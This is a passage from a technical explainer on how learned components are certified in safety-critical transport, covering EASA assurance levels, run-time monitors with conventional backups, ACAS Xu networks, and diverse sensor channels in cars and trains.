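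A function whose failure is hazardous normally needs level B, which is above EASA's present ceiling for learned components. A one-level reduction would lower the requirement to level C. If EASA keeps the ceiling and applies it after the reduction, a learned component could perform some hazardous functions without a second channel. If EASA applies the ceiling first, the reduction would help only with components that were already acceptable. In both cases, learned components still could not perform functions whose failure is catastrophic.

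### What the ceiling costs

The case against the ceiling is that it excludes many of the uses people most want machine learning for. It rules out the two cockpit systems for which Pascal Traverse tentatively suggested level B. Even the network that Luettig and colleagues use to control emergency lights would be too critical to use alone. On the broad reading of the ban, adding a conventional component alongside the network wouldn't make it acceptable unless the safety case held without the network.

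Refusing to approve a system also has risks if pilots go on having accidents it would have prevented. EASA accepts at least part of this. In a paper for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods couldn't achieve, but insisted that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants EASA to be more cautious. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It also considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for such uses. A second channel wouldn't answer that objection, because it would catch some of the network's errors without making the network easier to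 understand.

EASA has responded to the complaint about excluded uses by saying it will revisit the limits once it has more experience with machine learning. It hasn't given a date or said how much experience would be enough. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun alerts as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. These should produce useful experience, but only with systems that warn a crew, a task quite different from landing the aircraft.

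Service experience might support a move to level B, though slowly. A move to level A would have to rest mainly on better methods of assurance or on confidence in the other channel. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft carry the same learned component and each flies 3,000 hours a year. With no failures, it would take about five weeks to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-5}$ per hour, the limit for major failures. It would take ten years to reach the $10^{-7}$ limit for hazardous failures and 1,000 years to reach the $10^{-9}$ limit for catastrophic ones. These estimates also assume that nobody retrains the model and that flying conditions stay the same.

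This risks circularity, because a component that EASA won't approve can't build up experience in service. If *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes it correctly, the third issue of the concept paper addresses this by letting applicants gather data through "shadow operations", in which the system runs in real conditions without being relied on. An airline could carry the camera-based landing channel this way for years, recording what it would have done on each approach. Comparing those records with the conventional channel's would also show how often both went wrong on the same approach.

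## Pairing a learned component with a conventional one

EASA's ceiling is level C, but many of the jobs people want neural networks to do are more critical than that. One response is to use conventional software as the network's dissimilar partner, and to base the safety case on that software rather than on the network. The network does the job in normal operation, while the conventional software monitors it for dangerous behaviour and can overrule it.

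Engineers call this run-time assurance, because much of the protection comes from checks that run while the system operates. The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, trustworthy controller protects a more capable one that nobody can fully verify.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

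*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which an aircraft steers itself along taxiways and runways. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers to reduce that distance. If the estimate is badly wrong, the aircraft can run off the pavement.

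Collins followed a practice from the standards body ASTM, which wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but thinks it may also suit some crewed ones. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. It works like this:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data and rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees.
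2. The "complex function" produces its output. This is ASTM's name for any part that nobody has developed to normal aviation standards, which here means the network.
3. A safety monitor compares that output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a threshold.
4. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the complex function and connect a recovery function, a simpler backup that keeps the aircraft safe.
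5. The monitor may reconnect the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

In the Collins demonstration, the monitor makes its own estimate of the distance from the centreline, preferably from GPS. The backup slows or stops the aircraft, but steers no better than the network. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

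The threshold has to allow for delays and position error. Suppose a wheel leaves the pavement when the aircraft is 10 metres off the centreline, the aircraft can drift sideways at 1 metre per second, and the system takes four seconds to detect the problem and stop the aircraft. The monitor then has to act by 6 metres. If its position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, it has to act by 4 metres.

To test the design, Collins deliberately trained its networks badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened and the aircraft stayed safe, which Cofer presents as evidence that the design can tolerate defects in the network. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works against large, obvious errors, but not what share of all dangerous errors the monitor would catch.

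### Where the high assurance level goes

The conventional parts carry the high assurance level. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, they need the level that the network's function would require. If that is level A, the monitor, the switch, the backup and the input manager all need level A.

The reasoning is the same as for a D(D) and QM(D) split in a car. The safety case relies on the conventional parts to contain anything the network might do, so the network needs no assurance level under ASTM's practice. It could be a component from the car industry whose source code the aircraft manufacturer has never seen.

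This approach replaces a problem that nobody knows how to solve, developing a network to level A, with one that the industry solves routinely. It is worthwhile only if the conventional parts are fairly simple. Littlewood and Rushby have argued that a simple enough monitor deserves extra confidence because it may well have no faults.

ASTM gives an example in which the complex function is a human pilot. Some US Air Force F-16s have a system that monitors the aircraft's path and takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. It flies a recovery manoeuvre, then hands control back. The system only has to calculate whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and how to avoid it, not whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

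On an airliner, the learned component would still need assurance. If a failure could be catastrophic and EASA allowed the pairing, the network would have to be at exactly level C, the lowest level that ARP4754B allows beside a level A item and the highest that EASA accepts for a network.

### A network in place of collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. Once a second, it takes as inputs the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft and the time until they lose vertical separation. It uses precomputed tables to choose one of five instructions: carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

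The tables occupy about 4 gigabytes, and hardly any memory of that size meets avionics requirements. Neural networks can approximate the tables in 3 megabytes, according to Pagetti (2023). But an approximation will sometimes give a different turn from the one in the tables, possibly when the choice matters.

Damour and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore kept the original tables for situations in which the networks might go wrong. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a narrow range of distances, directions and headings. For every box, they used proof tools to check whether the networks could only give instructions that the tables also give there. In flight, a conventional program finds the box the aircraft is in and uses the networks if they passed the check for that box. Otherwise it uses a stored extract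 from the tables.

The list of boxes that failed, and so needed the extract, shrank from 974 kilobytes with an earlier network design to about 4 kilobytes with one that the team trained to follow the tables more closely. At 24 bytes per box, the shorter list holds about 170 boxes, or fewer than one in 1,000.

This case suits a conventional partner about as well as any could. The tables define the right answer for every situation, so the team could find the networks' errors before flight, and the onboard program doesn't have to recognise them as they happen. The networks also receive distances and speeds instead of images. If the sensors fail to detect the other aircraft, neither the networks nor the tables will help.

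The proof is also narrower than a certified system would need. It covers only horizontal turns and fixes each aircraft's speed at a value the team considers usually the worst case. Even with these limits, the slower proof tools ran for two to three days on each network design, and covering all speeds would take 121 times as many boxes.

### What a monitor is worth

When nobody can list a network's errors in advance, the applicant has to estimate what share of them the monitor will catch. If the network produces dangerous outputs at a rate $h$ and the monitor misses a share $m$ of them, undetected dangerous outputs occur at a rate of $h \times m$.

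If a network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of them, one error gets through every 100,000 hours. This rate, $10^{-5}$ per hour, is the limit for a major failure condition. To meet the $10^{-7}$ limit for hazardous conditions, the monitor could miss only one error in 10,000, and for catastrophic conditions, only one in a million.

As with the runway detector's shape check, the applicant must measure $m$ on the network's own errors but doesn't have to assume independence. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of errors in clear weather and 20% in fog. It misses about 2% overall if a tenth of the network's errors happen in fog, and 18% if nine-tenths do. An applicant who tests the monitor by inserting errors at random could easily measure 2% when the true figure is 18%.

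A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If false alarms occur at a rate $f$, and any intervention has a probability $b$ of causing an accident itself, the total accident rate is

$$R = hm + b\,[f + h(1-m)]$$

Here every dangerous output that gets through counts as an accident, which is pessimistic. For the taxiing aircraft, $b$ might be the chance that another aircraft hits it after it stops on a runway. The following made-up figures use one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and a one in 10,000 chance that an intervention causes an accident:

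| Monitor setting | Errors missed | False alarms | Accidents per million hours from missed errors | Accidents per million hours from interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | One in 300 hours | 100 | 0.4 | About 100 |
| Medium | 1% | One in 30 hours | 10 | 3.4 | About 13 |
| Strict | 0.1% | One in 3 hours | 1 | 33 | About 34 |

The strict monitor catches the most errors but causes more accidents overall than the medium one. Even the medium one raises more than 30 false alarms for every real error. The medium setting also requires a very good monitor, because if the monitor checks the aircraft ten times a second, one false alarm in 30 hours is about one in a million checks.

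ASTM tells designers to set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is acceptable and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. It also tells them not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The formula shows why, since the same monitor misses ten times as many errors if the network makes ten times as many.

According to ASTM, one advantage of the approach is that manufacturers could update the network after certification with little further approval. This is reasonable if the monitor catches every dangerous output, whatever produced it. But if the safety case depends on a measured value of $m$, the manufacturer would have to measure $m$ again for a new network, because it may make different errors.

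### What the authorities support

EASA's 2024 concept paper includes a version of this approach called safety risk mitigation. EASA expects that some applicants will not meet every objective for learning assurance and for explaining the network's behaviour, because engineers can't always open the "AI black box" far enough. After planning the rest of the work, an applicant must decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection and, if so, provide one.

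EASA's main suggestion is to monitor the network's output, disable the system if the output is wrong and recover through a traditional backup, which may have to be independent of the network. EASA considers an extra layer of protection more likely to be necessary if the network has a more critical job or more authority to act. The layer can compensate for missing evidence about the network, but the objectives don't offer the applicant a lower assurance level for adding it.

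The layer also cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethics assessment. This restriction is easy to justify for the safety assessment because engineers use it to decide what the monitor should look for. If nobody considered that another aircraft might be parked on the taxiway, the monitor would check only that the wheels were on the pavement and would not prevent a collision.

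Halldale lists safety risk mitigation among the elements of EASA's proposed rules, so the idea seems likely to outlast the concept paper.

The UK's military regulator comes closer to offering a lower level. The Military Aviation Authority's October 2025 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, advises designers to make AI components less critical where practicable, for example by bounding the system's behaviour with safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques". A less critical component would normally need less assurance, though the notice doesn't specify how much less.

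The Military Aviation Authority gives this advice because the risks from AI can be hard to quantify, and it can't currently prescribe a way to resolve them that doesn't rely on the system's architecture. It also wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any estimate of the risk, so an applicant who used the formula above would need to give a range for $m$. The notice is guidance, and for certified aircraft the applicant still has to agree an approach with the authority for each project.

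### Could the monitor do the network's job?

The main objection is that engineers may not be able to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Cofer's own slides list this as a potential problem. There is good reason to doubt that engineers can do it for perception. Companies train networks to find pedestrians because nobody has written a conventional program that does it nearly as well. To detect that the network had missed a pedestrian, a conventional monitor would have to find the pedestrian itself, and the manufacturer could then use the monitor instead of the network.

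ASTM has a rule that makes this objection harder to avoid. Let $D_M$ be the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ the conditions in which a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The designer may use the system only where both work:

$$D_{RTA} = D_M \cap D_{RF}$$

Adding monitors or backups can enlarge this region. But if a manufacturer wants a network because it works in conditions where no conventional method does, the rule excludes those conditions.

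One reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This is convincing for planning and control. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system can't plan a mission, so it doesn't replace the pilot. Similarly, a program can check that a proposed route avoids mapped terrain even if it can't choose a good route.

In perception, a conventional checking program is much more useful against a network's false detections than against its missed ones. If the network detects a runway, the program can check that part of the image for straight edges that meet at the expected angles. If the network detects no pedestrians, the program has to search the whole image. This limitation matters for pedestrian detectors, where missed detections are usually worse than false ones.

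Physical plausibility checks help with errors that appear suddenly. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, at no more than 10 degrees to the centreline, moves sideways by at most 17 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the network's estimate jumps by 3 metres in that time, the monitor can reject it. But an error that grows by 10 centimetres every tenth of a second would pass the check and reach 3 metres in three seconds. A constant error would pass too. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the software company Daedalean, examines a related system that adds run-time monitoring and conventional tracking to a network that spots other aircraft. The tracking follows each aircraft from one image to the next.

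A different sensor is a stronger answer where it can measure the same quantity directly. In the taxiing demonstration, GPS gives the aircraft's position without interpreting an image. The monitor can also be less precise than the network, because keeping the wheels on the pavement requires less accuracy than following the centreline. If GPS were always available and precise enough to steer by, the objection would succeed and the aircraft wouldn't need the network for this job.

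GPS is not always available, so Collins added two more monitors. One detects the painted centreline with conventional image processing, though glare could affect it and the network at the same time. The other uses inertial sensors to calculate the aircraft's movement from its acceleration. It works in any weather, but only briefly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

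For detecting pedestrians, the other sensor might be a laser rangefinder. A conventional program can use it to detect that something solid is ahead without recognising what it is. That may be enough for emergency braking, but the program will also react to some harmless objects. To ignore them, it would have to recognise what they are, which is the problem the network was there to solve.

The backup can be much simpler than the network because it only has to bring the aircraft to a safe state, for example by stopping it on a taxiway or abandoning a landing. In a German drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over people. A simple backup works for tasks with a safe state that the system can reach quickly. It is much less useful for a system that has to land an aircraft after the pilots become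 incapacitated, because abandoning the landing only postpones the problem. A system with a simple backup also still needs a monitor that detects when to use it.

ASTM also allows a person to be the backup. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes practice dogfights in which learned software flew the X-62A, a US Air Force research jet, with safety pilots on board. The pilots could disconnect the software at any time but never had to during the dogfights. People can notice an object that the learned component missed and no conventional program would find, but only if they are watching and have time to react.

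The case for pairing a learned component with a conventional one is therefore strongest for collision-avoidance logic, route planning and steering along a mapped taxiway. It is weakest for detecting people and objects that are not on a map and have no transponder. A manufacturer that wants a second channel for that task may have to use another learned component.

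## Crediting diverse learned channels in cars and trains

Car makers most want a safety margin in detecting pedestrians, but adding a conventional channel to a neural network helps little with that task. They can instead pair two learned channels that use different sensors. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies chips and driving software to car makers, has made the best-known argument for doing this and for treating the pair as far more reliable than either channel alone.

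### Two full models of the road

Most automated cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Usually one program combines their readings into a single model of the surroundings. Writing at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, Weast (2020) objects in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that sensors used this way overlap but are not independent. The software expects all three kinds of reading, so mud on the camera or a metal plate that disrupts the radar can spoil the whole model.

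Mobileye built two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production car would carry both systems, and each would detect everything the car needs to know about. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this design with complementary sensors, where the camera covers some parts of the scene and the radar or lidar covers others. If one of Mobileye's systems stops working, the car can keep driving on the other.

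There is a good argument for giving a camera channel and a lidar channel more credit than two versions of a program, because the channels start from different physical measurements. A camera needs outside light, while a lidar supplies its own, so darkness can hide a pedestrian from the camera but not from the lidar. A black coat that reflects very little laser light may still stand out in a camera image.

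Perception errors are also common enough to count, so a manufacturer can replay the same recorded drives through both channels and look for pedestrians that both missed. The same test is not useful for two certified flight control programs, because they hardly ever fail.

Mobileye goes further by splitting the sensors between channels to make them more independent, then multiplying the channels' chances of missing a critical object to get the chance that both miss it. In Weast's example, each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, so the pair has one in 100 million hours if the two are independent. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving would make it 2,000 times safer.

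Validating the channels separately matters commercially because it would reduce testing. Mobileye estimates that each channel would need tens of thousands of hours of recordings, whereas a system that combines the sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours, and again after every software update. Mobileye is therefore claiming that the channels' failure probabilities can be multiplied, a credit that conventional software almost never gets.

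Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison is imperfect because phones mostly crash from internal faults, while a perception channel often fails because of something on the road, which can affect both channels at once.

Mobileye's more recent argument is easier to defend. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025) describes a division of errors into four types, each with its own remedy:

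- Planning errors, such as misjudging what another driver will do, call for a formal model of safe driving.
- Identifiable failures, such as a broken sensor, call for ordinary functional safety work under ISO 26262.
- Reproducible errors are ones that engineers can recreate on a test track, such as failing to detect a baby lying on the road. Engineers have to eliminate these if the risk is unreasonable.
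- Rare errors that nobody can easily predict or reproduce call for redundancy.

This requires less of redundancy. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone, and engineers who look for reproducible errors will find many of those inputs and fix the errors. But nobody understands the errors that remain, so it is difficult to argue that two channels fail for different reasons.

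### Why not train one network on everything?

A single large network could in principle learn how much to trust each sensor. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that training tends to go wrong when some sensors are much easier to learn from than others, and they give a small mathematical example.

Let the right answer $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, for instance "brake" or "don't brake". Radar and lidar each give $y$ directly, with a small probability $\epsilon$ of error. The camera's evidence is just as good but harder to extract. It gives three numbers whose product equals $y$, with the same probability of error, but no single number gives any information about $y$.

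Training a separate network for each sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^2$. A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error of $\epsilon$ for about $T/\epsilon$ steps, where $T$ is the time it would take to learn the camera's evidence alone. If $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000, that is a thousand times as long as $T$. This is probably because the network soon gets nearly every example right by copying the radar or lidar, which leaves very few examples from which it can learn to use the camera.

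The example is a good reason to train channels separately, but it can't justify multiplying their failure probabilities, because it assumes that the three sensors' errors are independent.

### When the channels disagree

Multiplying the probabilities of a miss only makes sense if the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle. But then a false detection in either channel also makes it brake. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, raises a false alarm on one stretch of clear road in 1,000, and makes its errors independently of the others:

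| Channels | The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | Either detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two | Both detect an obstacle | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | At least two detect an obstacle | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Weast plays down false braking as merely uncomfortable if other drivers keep a safe distance, but many don't. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and gives unnecessary emergency braking its own safety requirement. The design has separate radar, lidar and camera channels, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it.

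A majority vote works for yes-or-no decisions, but not when three channels put the edge of the lane in three different places. For such cases, Mobileye proposed a scheme in 2024 called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system produces an answer, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's answer otherwise. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback.

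A single failure can't produce a wrong answer. If the primary puts the lane in the wrong place, the guardian rejects it and the fallback takes over. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the fallback still provides a good one. At least two of the three must fail for the answer to be wrong, so if each fails with probability $\epsilon$, the car gets a wrong answer with probability about $3\epsilon^2$. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz present this as a theorem that assumes the failures are independent.

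The scheme resembles the monitor and backup on the taxiing aircraft, except that all three parts can be learned and none has to be right every time. The guardian has the same difficulty as a monitor, because it must estimate fairly well where the right lane is in order to reject a wrong one. Radar can't detect painted lines, so a radar-based guardian would have to infer the lane's position from barriers and other vehicles.

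The way sensors are grouped into channels also matters. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane, and the camera channel detects it but the radar and lidar channels don't. In a three-way vote, radar and lidar outvote the camera. Primary-Guardian-Fallback with the roles above gives the same result. In Mobileye's original design, radar and lidar form a single channel. If either channel can brake, the camera could still stop the car, so this design handles the hazard better than a three-way vote.

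### The case for a single kind of sensor

Tesla takes the opposite approach. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz list its system as camera-only, with one network trained end to end, and Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* calls its approach vision-centric. The argument associated with Tesla is that different kinds of sensor will contradict each other, and the car then has to choose which reading to use. If the radar is usually wrong when it disagrees with the camera, using its reading makes the car perform worse, and ignoring it leaves no reason to have the radar. The money might be better spent on improving the cameras and collecting more training data.

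Hatton's question of whether one good version is better than several ordinary ones applies here too, and the answer depends on how good the second sensor is. Suppose a camera channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, while a cheap radar channel misses half of all obstacles and raises ten times as many false alarms as the camera. Letting either channel brake would at best halve the misses but would increase false braking elevenfold, a trade few manufacturers would want.

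The argument for removing the radar is much weaker when the second channel is good. Removing it ends the disagreements between the sensors but doesn't correct the camera's errors. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the car has no other sensor, the car doesn't brake. Disagreements also show engineers which recordings to examine.

A manufacturer that uses only cameras also gives up most of its claim to credit for diversity. It can still vary the software, as Mobileye does within its camera channel by detecting vehicles both from their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras. But low sun can blind the cameras that both methods use. Without that credit, the manufacturer would have to show directly that the whole system fails rarely enough, which takes an enormous amount of driving. Mobileye, which sells an alternative to camera-only systems, doubts that more data will make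 them reliable enough.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Suppose a driverless car has to brake for any pedestrian in its path, and the manufacturer's hazard analysis puts this requirement at ASIL D. The manufacturer wants to split it into ASIL B(D) for a camera channel and ASIL B(D) for a radar-and-lidar channel. Either channel could request braking. The brakes and the part that combines the channels' requests would stay at ASIL D.

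ISO 26262 allows the split only if each half meets the original requirement alone, and Werling and colleagues conclude that perception channels can't. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, thorough testing will always find some that the channel missed. They accept that the redundancy in BMW's design stops a software fault in one channel from affecting the car, so lower levels would be reasonable in principle. But they keep every channel at its original level because they read the standard as requiring it.

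One of their examples, with simplified numbers, shows how far a single channel can fall short. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Sometimes the car in front swerves round a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car has to stop for it. In the example this happens once every 50 hours, and failing to react always causes a collision. One collision in ten causes an injury of the severity under consideration, and the manufacturer allows one such injury per billion hours from this cause. The system may therefore fail with a probability of

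$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is one failure in two million encounters. A channel that misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 fails 2,000 times too often to do the job alone. No single channel is good enough, which is why the manufacturer adds more of them and also why it can't claim the lower level.

Weakening the requirement, for example to detecting 99.9% of stopped vehicles, does not help. A channel could comply with that, but a car that detected only 99.9% of stopped vehicles would not be safe enough, so neither channel would achieve the purpose of the original requirement on its own.

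This seems too strict where software faults are concerned. Let $m$ be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle because its perception is imperfect, and $q$ the probability that a software fault has silently disabled it. If the channels are independent and either can brake, both fail with a probability of about

$$(m + q)^2$$

With $m$ at one in 1,000 and no software faults, the pair misses one obstacle in a million. If $q$ is one in 10,000, this rises by 21%, to 1.21 in a million. In a car with only one channel, the same $q$ would by itself be 200 times the allowance in BMW's example. Relaxing the software work somewhat therefore looks justified.

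But nobody knows what value of $q$ corresponds to ASIL B or ASIL D, since the levels aren't failure rates. The formula also assumes independence, which is in dispute. Werling and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could calculate how software faults and perception errors interact, and that a revised standard could specify which assumptions they may make.

BMW does claim the other kind of credit. Its safety assessment combines the channels' separate chances of a miss into one figure for the car, which greatly reduces the driving needed to support that figure. Engineers look for conditions that affect several channels, such as speed or the angle of the stopped vehicle, and include them in a statistical model instead of simply multiplying the chances together. They then run the model through many simulated encounters.

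BMW develops every channel to the full level and calculates a joint failure rate, whereas an aircraft manufacturer using two level B programs develops each to a lower level and claims no failure rate. BMW's framework supported the car's regulatory approval, so there is at least one precedent for accepting this approach, in a system limited to traffic jams.

### What the two channels would still share

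Before claiming either kind of credit, the manufacturer has to look for causes that could make both channels fail, and quite a few remain even when the channels use different sensors.

The obvious way to make learned channels differ is to train them on different data. BMW trains its channels on separate sets of field data to make simultaneous failures less likely. This helps when a failure comes from the examples that happened to go into one set, but much less if the same cars collected both sets on the same roads, because both sets may lack, for example, an overturned caravan or a person using a wheelchair in the carriageway.

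Labels are a less obvious source of shared errors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recordings automatically. Its task is easier than the car's because it can use later parts of the recording and a powerful 360-degree lidar. If manufacturers use such a system to label data for both channels, its mistakes end up in both. This could also undo some of the benefit of having different sensors. For example, if the labelling lidar gets no reflection from a person in a black coat, the camera network learns not to classify the person in the image as a pedestrian.

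Mobileye also trains networks for its products to imitate one large "teacher" network. Two channels that learned from the same teacher would probably share some of its errors, even if they used different sensors. A manufacturer could avoid this by using different labelling methods for the two channels and having people check a sample of each channel's labels.

Two diverse channels may still rely on the same map. Mobileye's safety method includes a detailed map built from data that customers' cars collect. If roadworks have moved the lanes since the last update, two channels that rely on the map can correctly detect a parked lorry but wrongly place it outside the car's path. In BMW's example, all the channels depend on the lane's position, which the car estimates from the camera and from a map with satellite positioning. To keep the example simple, Werling and colleagues leave out errors in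 this estimate, but a real analysis would have to include them.

A timing error shared by both channels is easy to overlook. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres in a tenth of a second. If both channels take the time from a clock that is a tenth of a second behind the one used to track the car's movement, both will misplace every stationary object by three metres, and their outputs will still match. Separate clocks, checked against each other, would expose the error.

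Finally, a planner has to decide what to do with the two models of the road. Mobileye uses a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to calculate, for example, a safe following distance. That distance depends on an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake. If the assumption is wrong, the car can crash even though both channels measured the gap correctly. The planner therefore has to meet the original ASIL by itself. This is much easier than developing a perception network to ASIL D, because at least this part of the planner is conventional and fairly simple.

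### What the standards and regulators offer

ISO 26262 deals with departures from what the designers specified, but a car may miss a pedestrian without any such departure. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers danger from functional insufficiencies, which Simkin (2021) explains as inadequate specifications or inadequate performance. Manufacturers can use redundancy to reduce such dangers, but ISO 21448 has no assurance levels that redundancy could lower. For self-driving cars, it suggests setting an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and deriving a target for each component from it. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about how to derive these targets, and the credit for a second channel depends on that step.

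ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to learned components. A second channel would belong in its section on architectural and development measures. But according to Werling and colleagues, the document's methods don't vary with the ASIL. So even if a manufacturer successfully argued for splitting the requirement between channels, reducing a perception network from ASIL D to ASIL B would save no work under ISO/PAS 8800 itself, though it would still save work on the conventional software around the network. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

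Outside the car industry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* summarises ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on using AI in safety functions. The report lists redundancy, diversity and ensembles (several models whose outputs the system combines) as possible safety measures, along with supervision and switching to another system. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance and can't grant credit. In 2021 Simkin expected a technical specification to follow it.

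Regulators have preferred to leave the question to the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, takes this approach, as do the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, reported in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Those rules require a safety case and a company-wide safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel set of rules also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

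The rules aren't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

| Document | What diverse learned channels can earn |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A lower ASIL, but only if each channel achieves the requirement alone |
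| ISO 21448 | Help in meeting a risk target for the whole vehicle; no levels to lower |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recognition as a design measure; methods are the same at every ASIL |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A place in a list of possible measures |
| UL 4600 and draft UN Regulation 185 | Whatever the manufacturer can justify in its safety case |

A safety case lets a manufacturer argue for a joint failure rate, as BMW did. It also means that two approval authorities could reach different conclusions about how independent the same two channels are.

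### Driverless trains

Many driverless metros avoid the perception problem by keeping people off the track with fences and platform doors. A driverless train on an ordinary line can't rely on these barriers, so it needs to detect people and objects ahead.

A pair of learned channels suits trains better than cars in one respect. A train can brake when either channel detects something, because the signalling keeps the next train at a distance. False alarms still have drawbacks, but they don't cause the rear-end collisions that make false braking such a problem on roads. A rail supplier can therefore get most of the benefit from two channels without a third to break ties.

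A camera channel and a lidar channel also look like good candidates for a lower SIL under EN 50129, since they use different technology and either could stop the train. But the supplier has to rule out dangerous common causes, and a train's long braking distance is a severe one. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, the rate in BMW's example, stops in about 20 metres. A train braking at 0.8 metres per second squared from 100 kilometres per hour needs about 480 metres.

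At that range, a person half a metre wide is about four pixels across in an image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are more than 80 centimetres apart by then, so they may miss the person entirely. The channels work on different physical principles, but both fail because the person is far away. More training won't fix this. The operator could run the train more slowly or buy sensors with a longer range. It could also mount sensors beside the track at stations and level crossings, where they would be closer to people.

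The rail industry's practice of deriving SILs from failure rates creates another risk. Suppose a train comes across a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, and each channel misses one person in 100, which is poor. If the channels are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million hours. That is $10^{-8}$ per hour, the edge of the SIL 4 range, so two mediocre detectors appear to meet the industry's strictest level. The rate is low largely because people are rarely on the track, and the rest depends on assuming that the channels are independent, which the braking distance alone makes doubtful.

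EN 50129 doesn't support using the table this way, because a network's missed detections are systematic. The rail software standard, EN 50716, isn't much more help, because diverse programming starts from a specification and nobody has specified what a person on a railway line looks like.

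## Do separately trained perception models fail on the same inputs?

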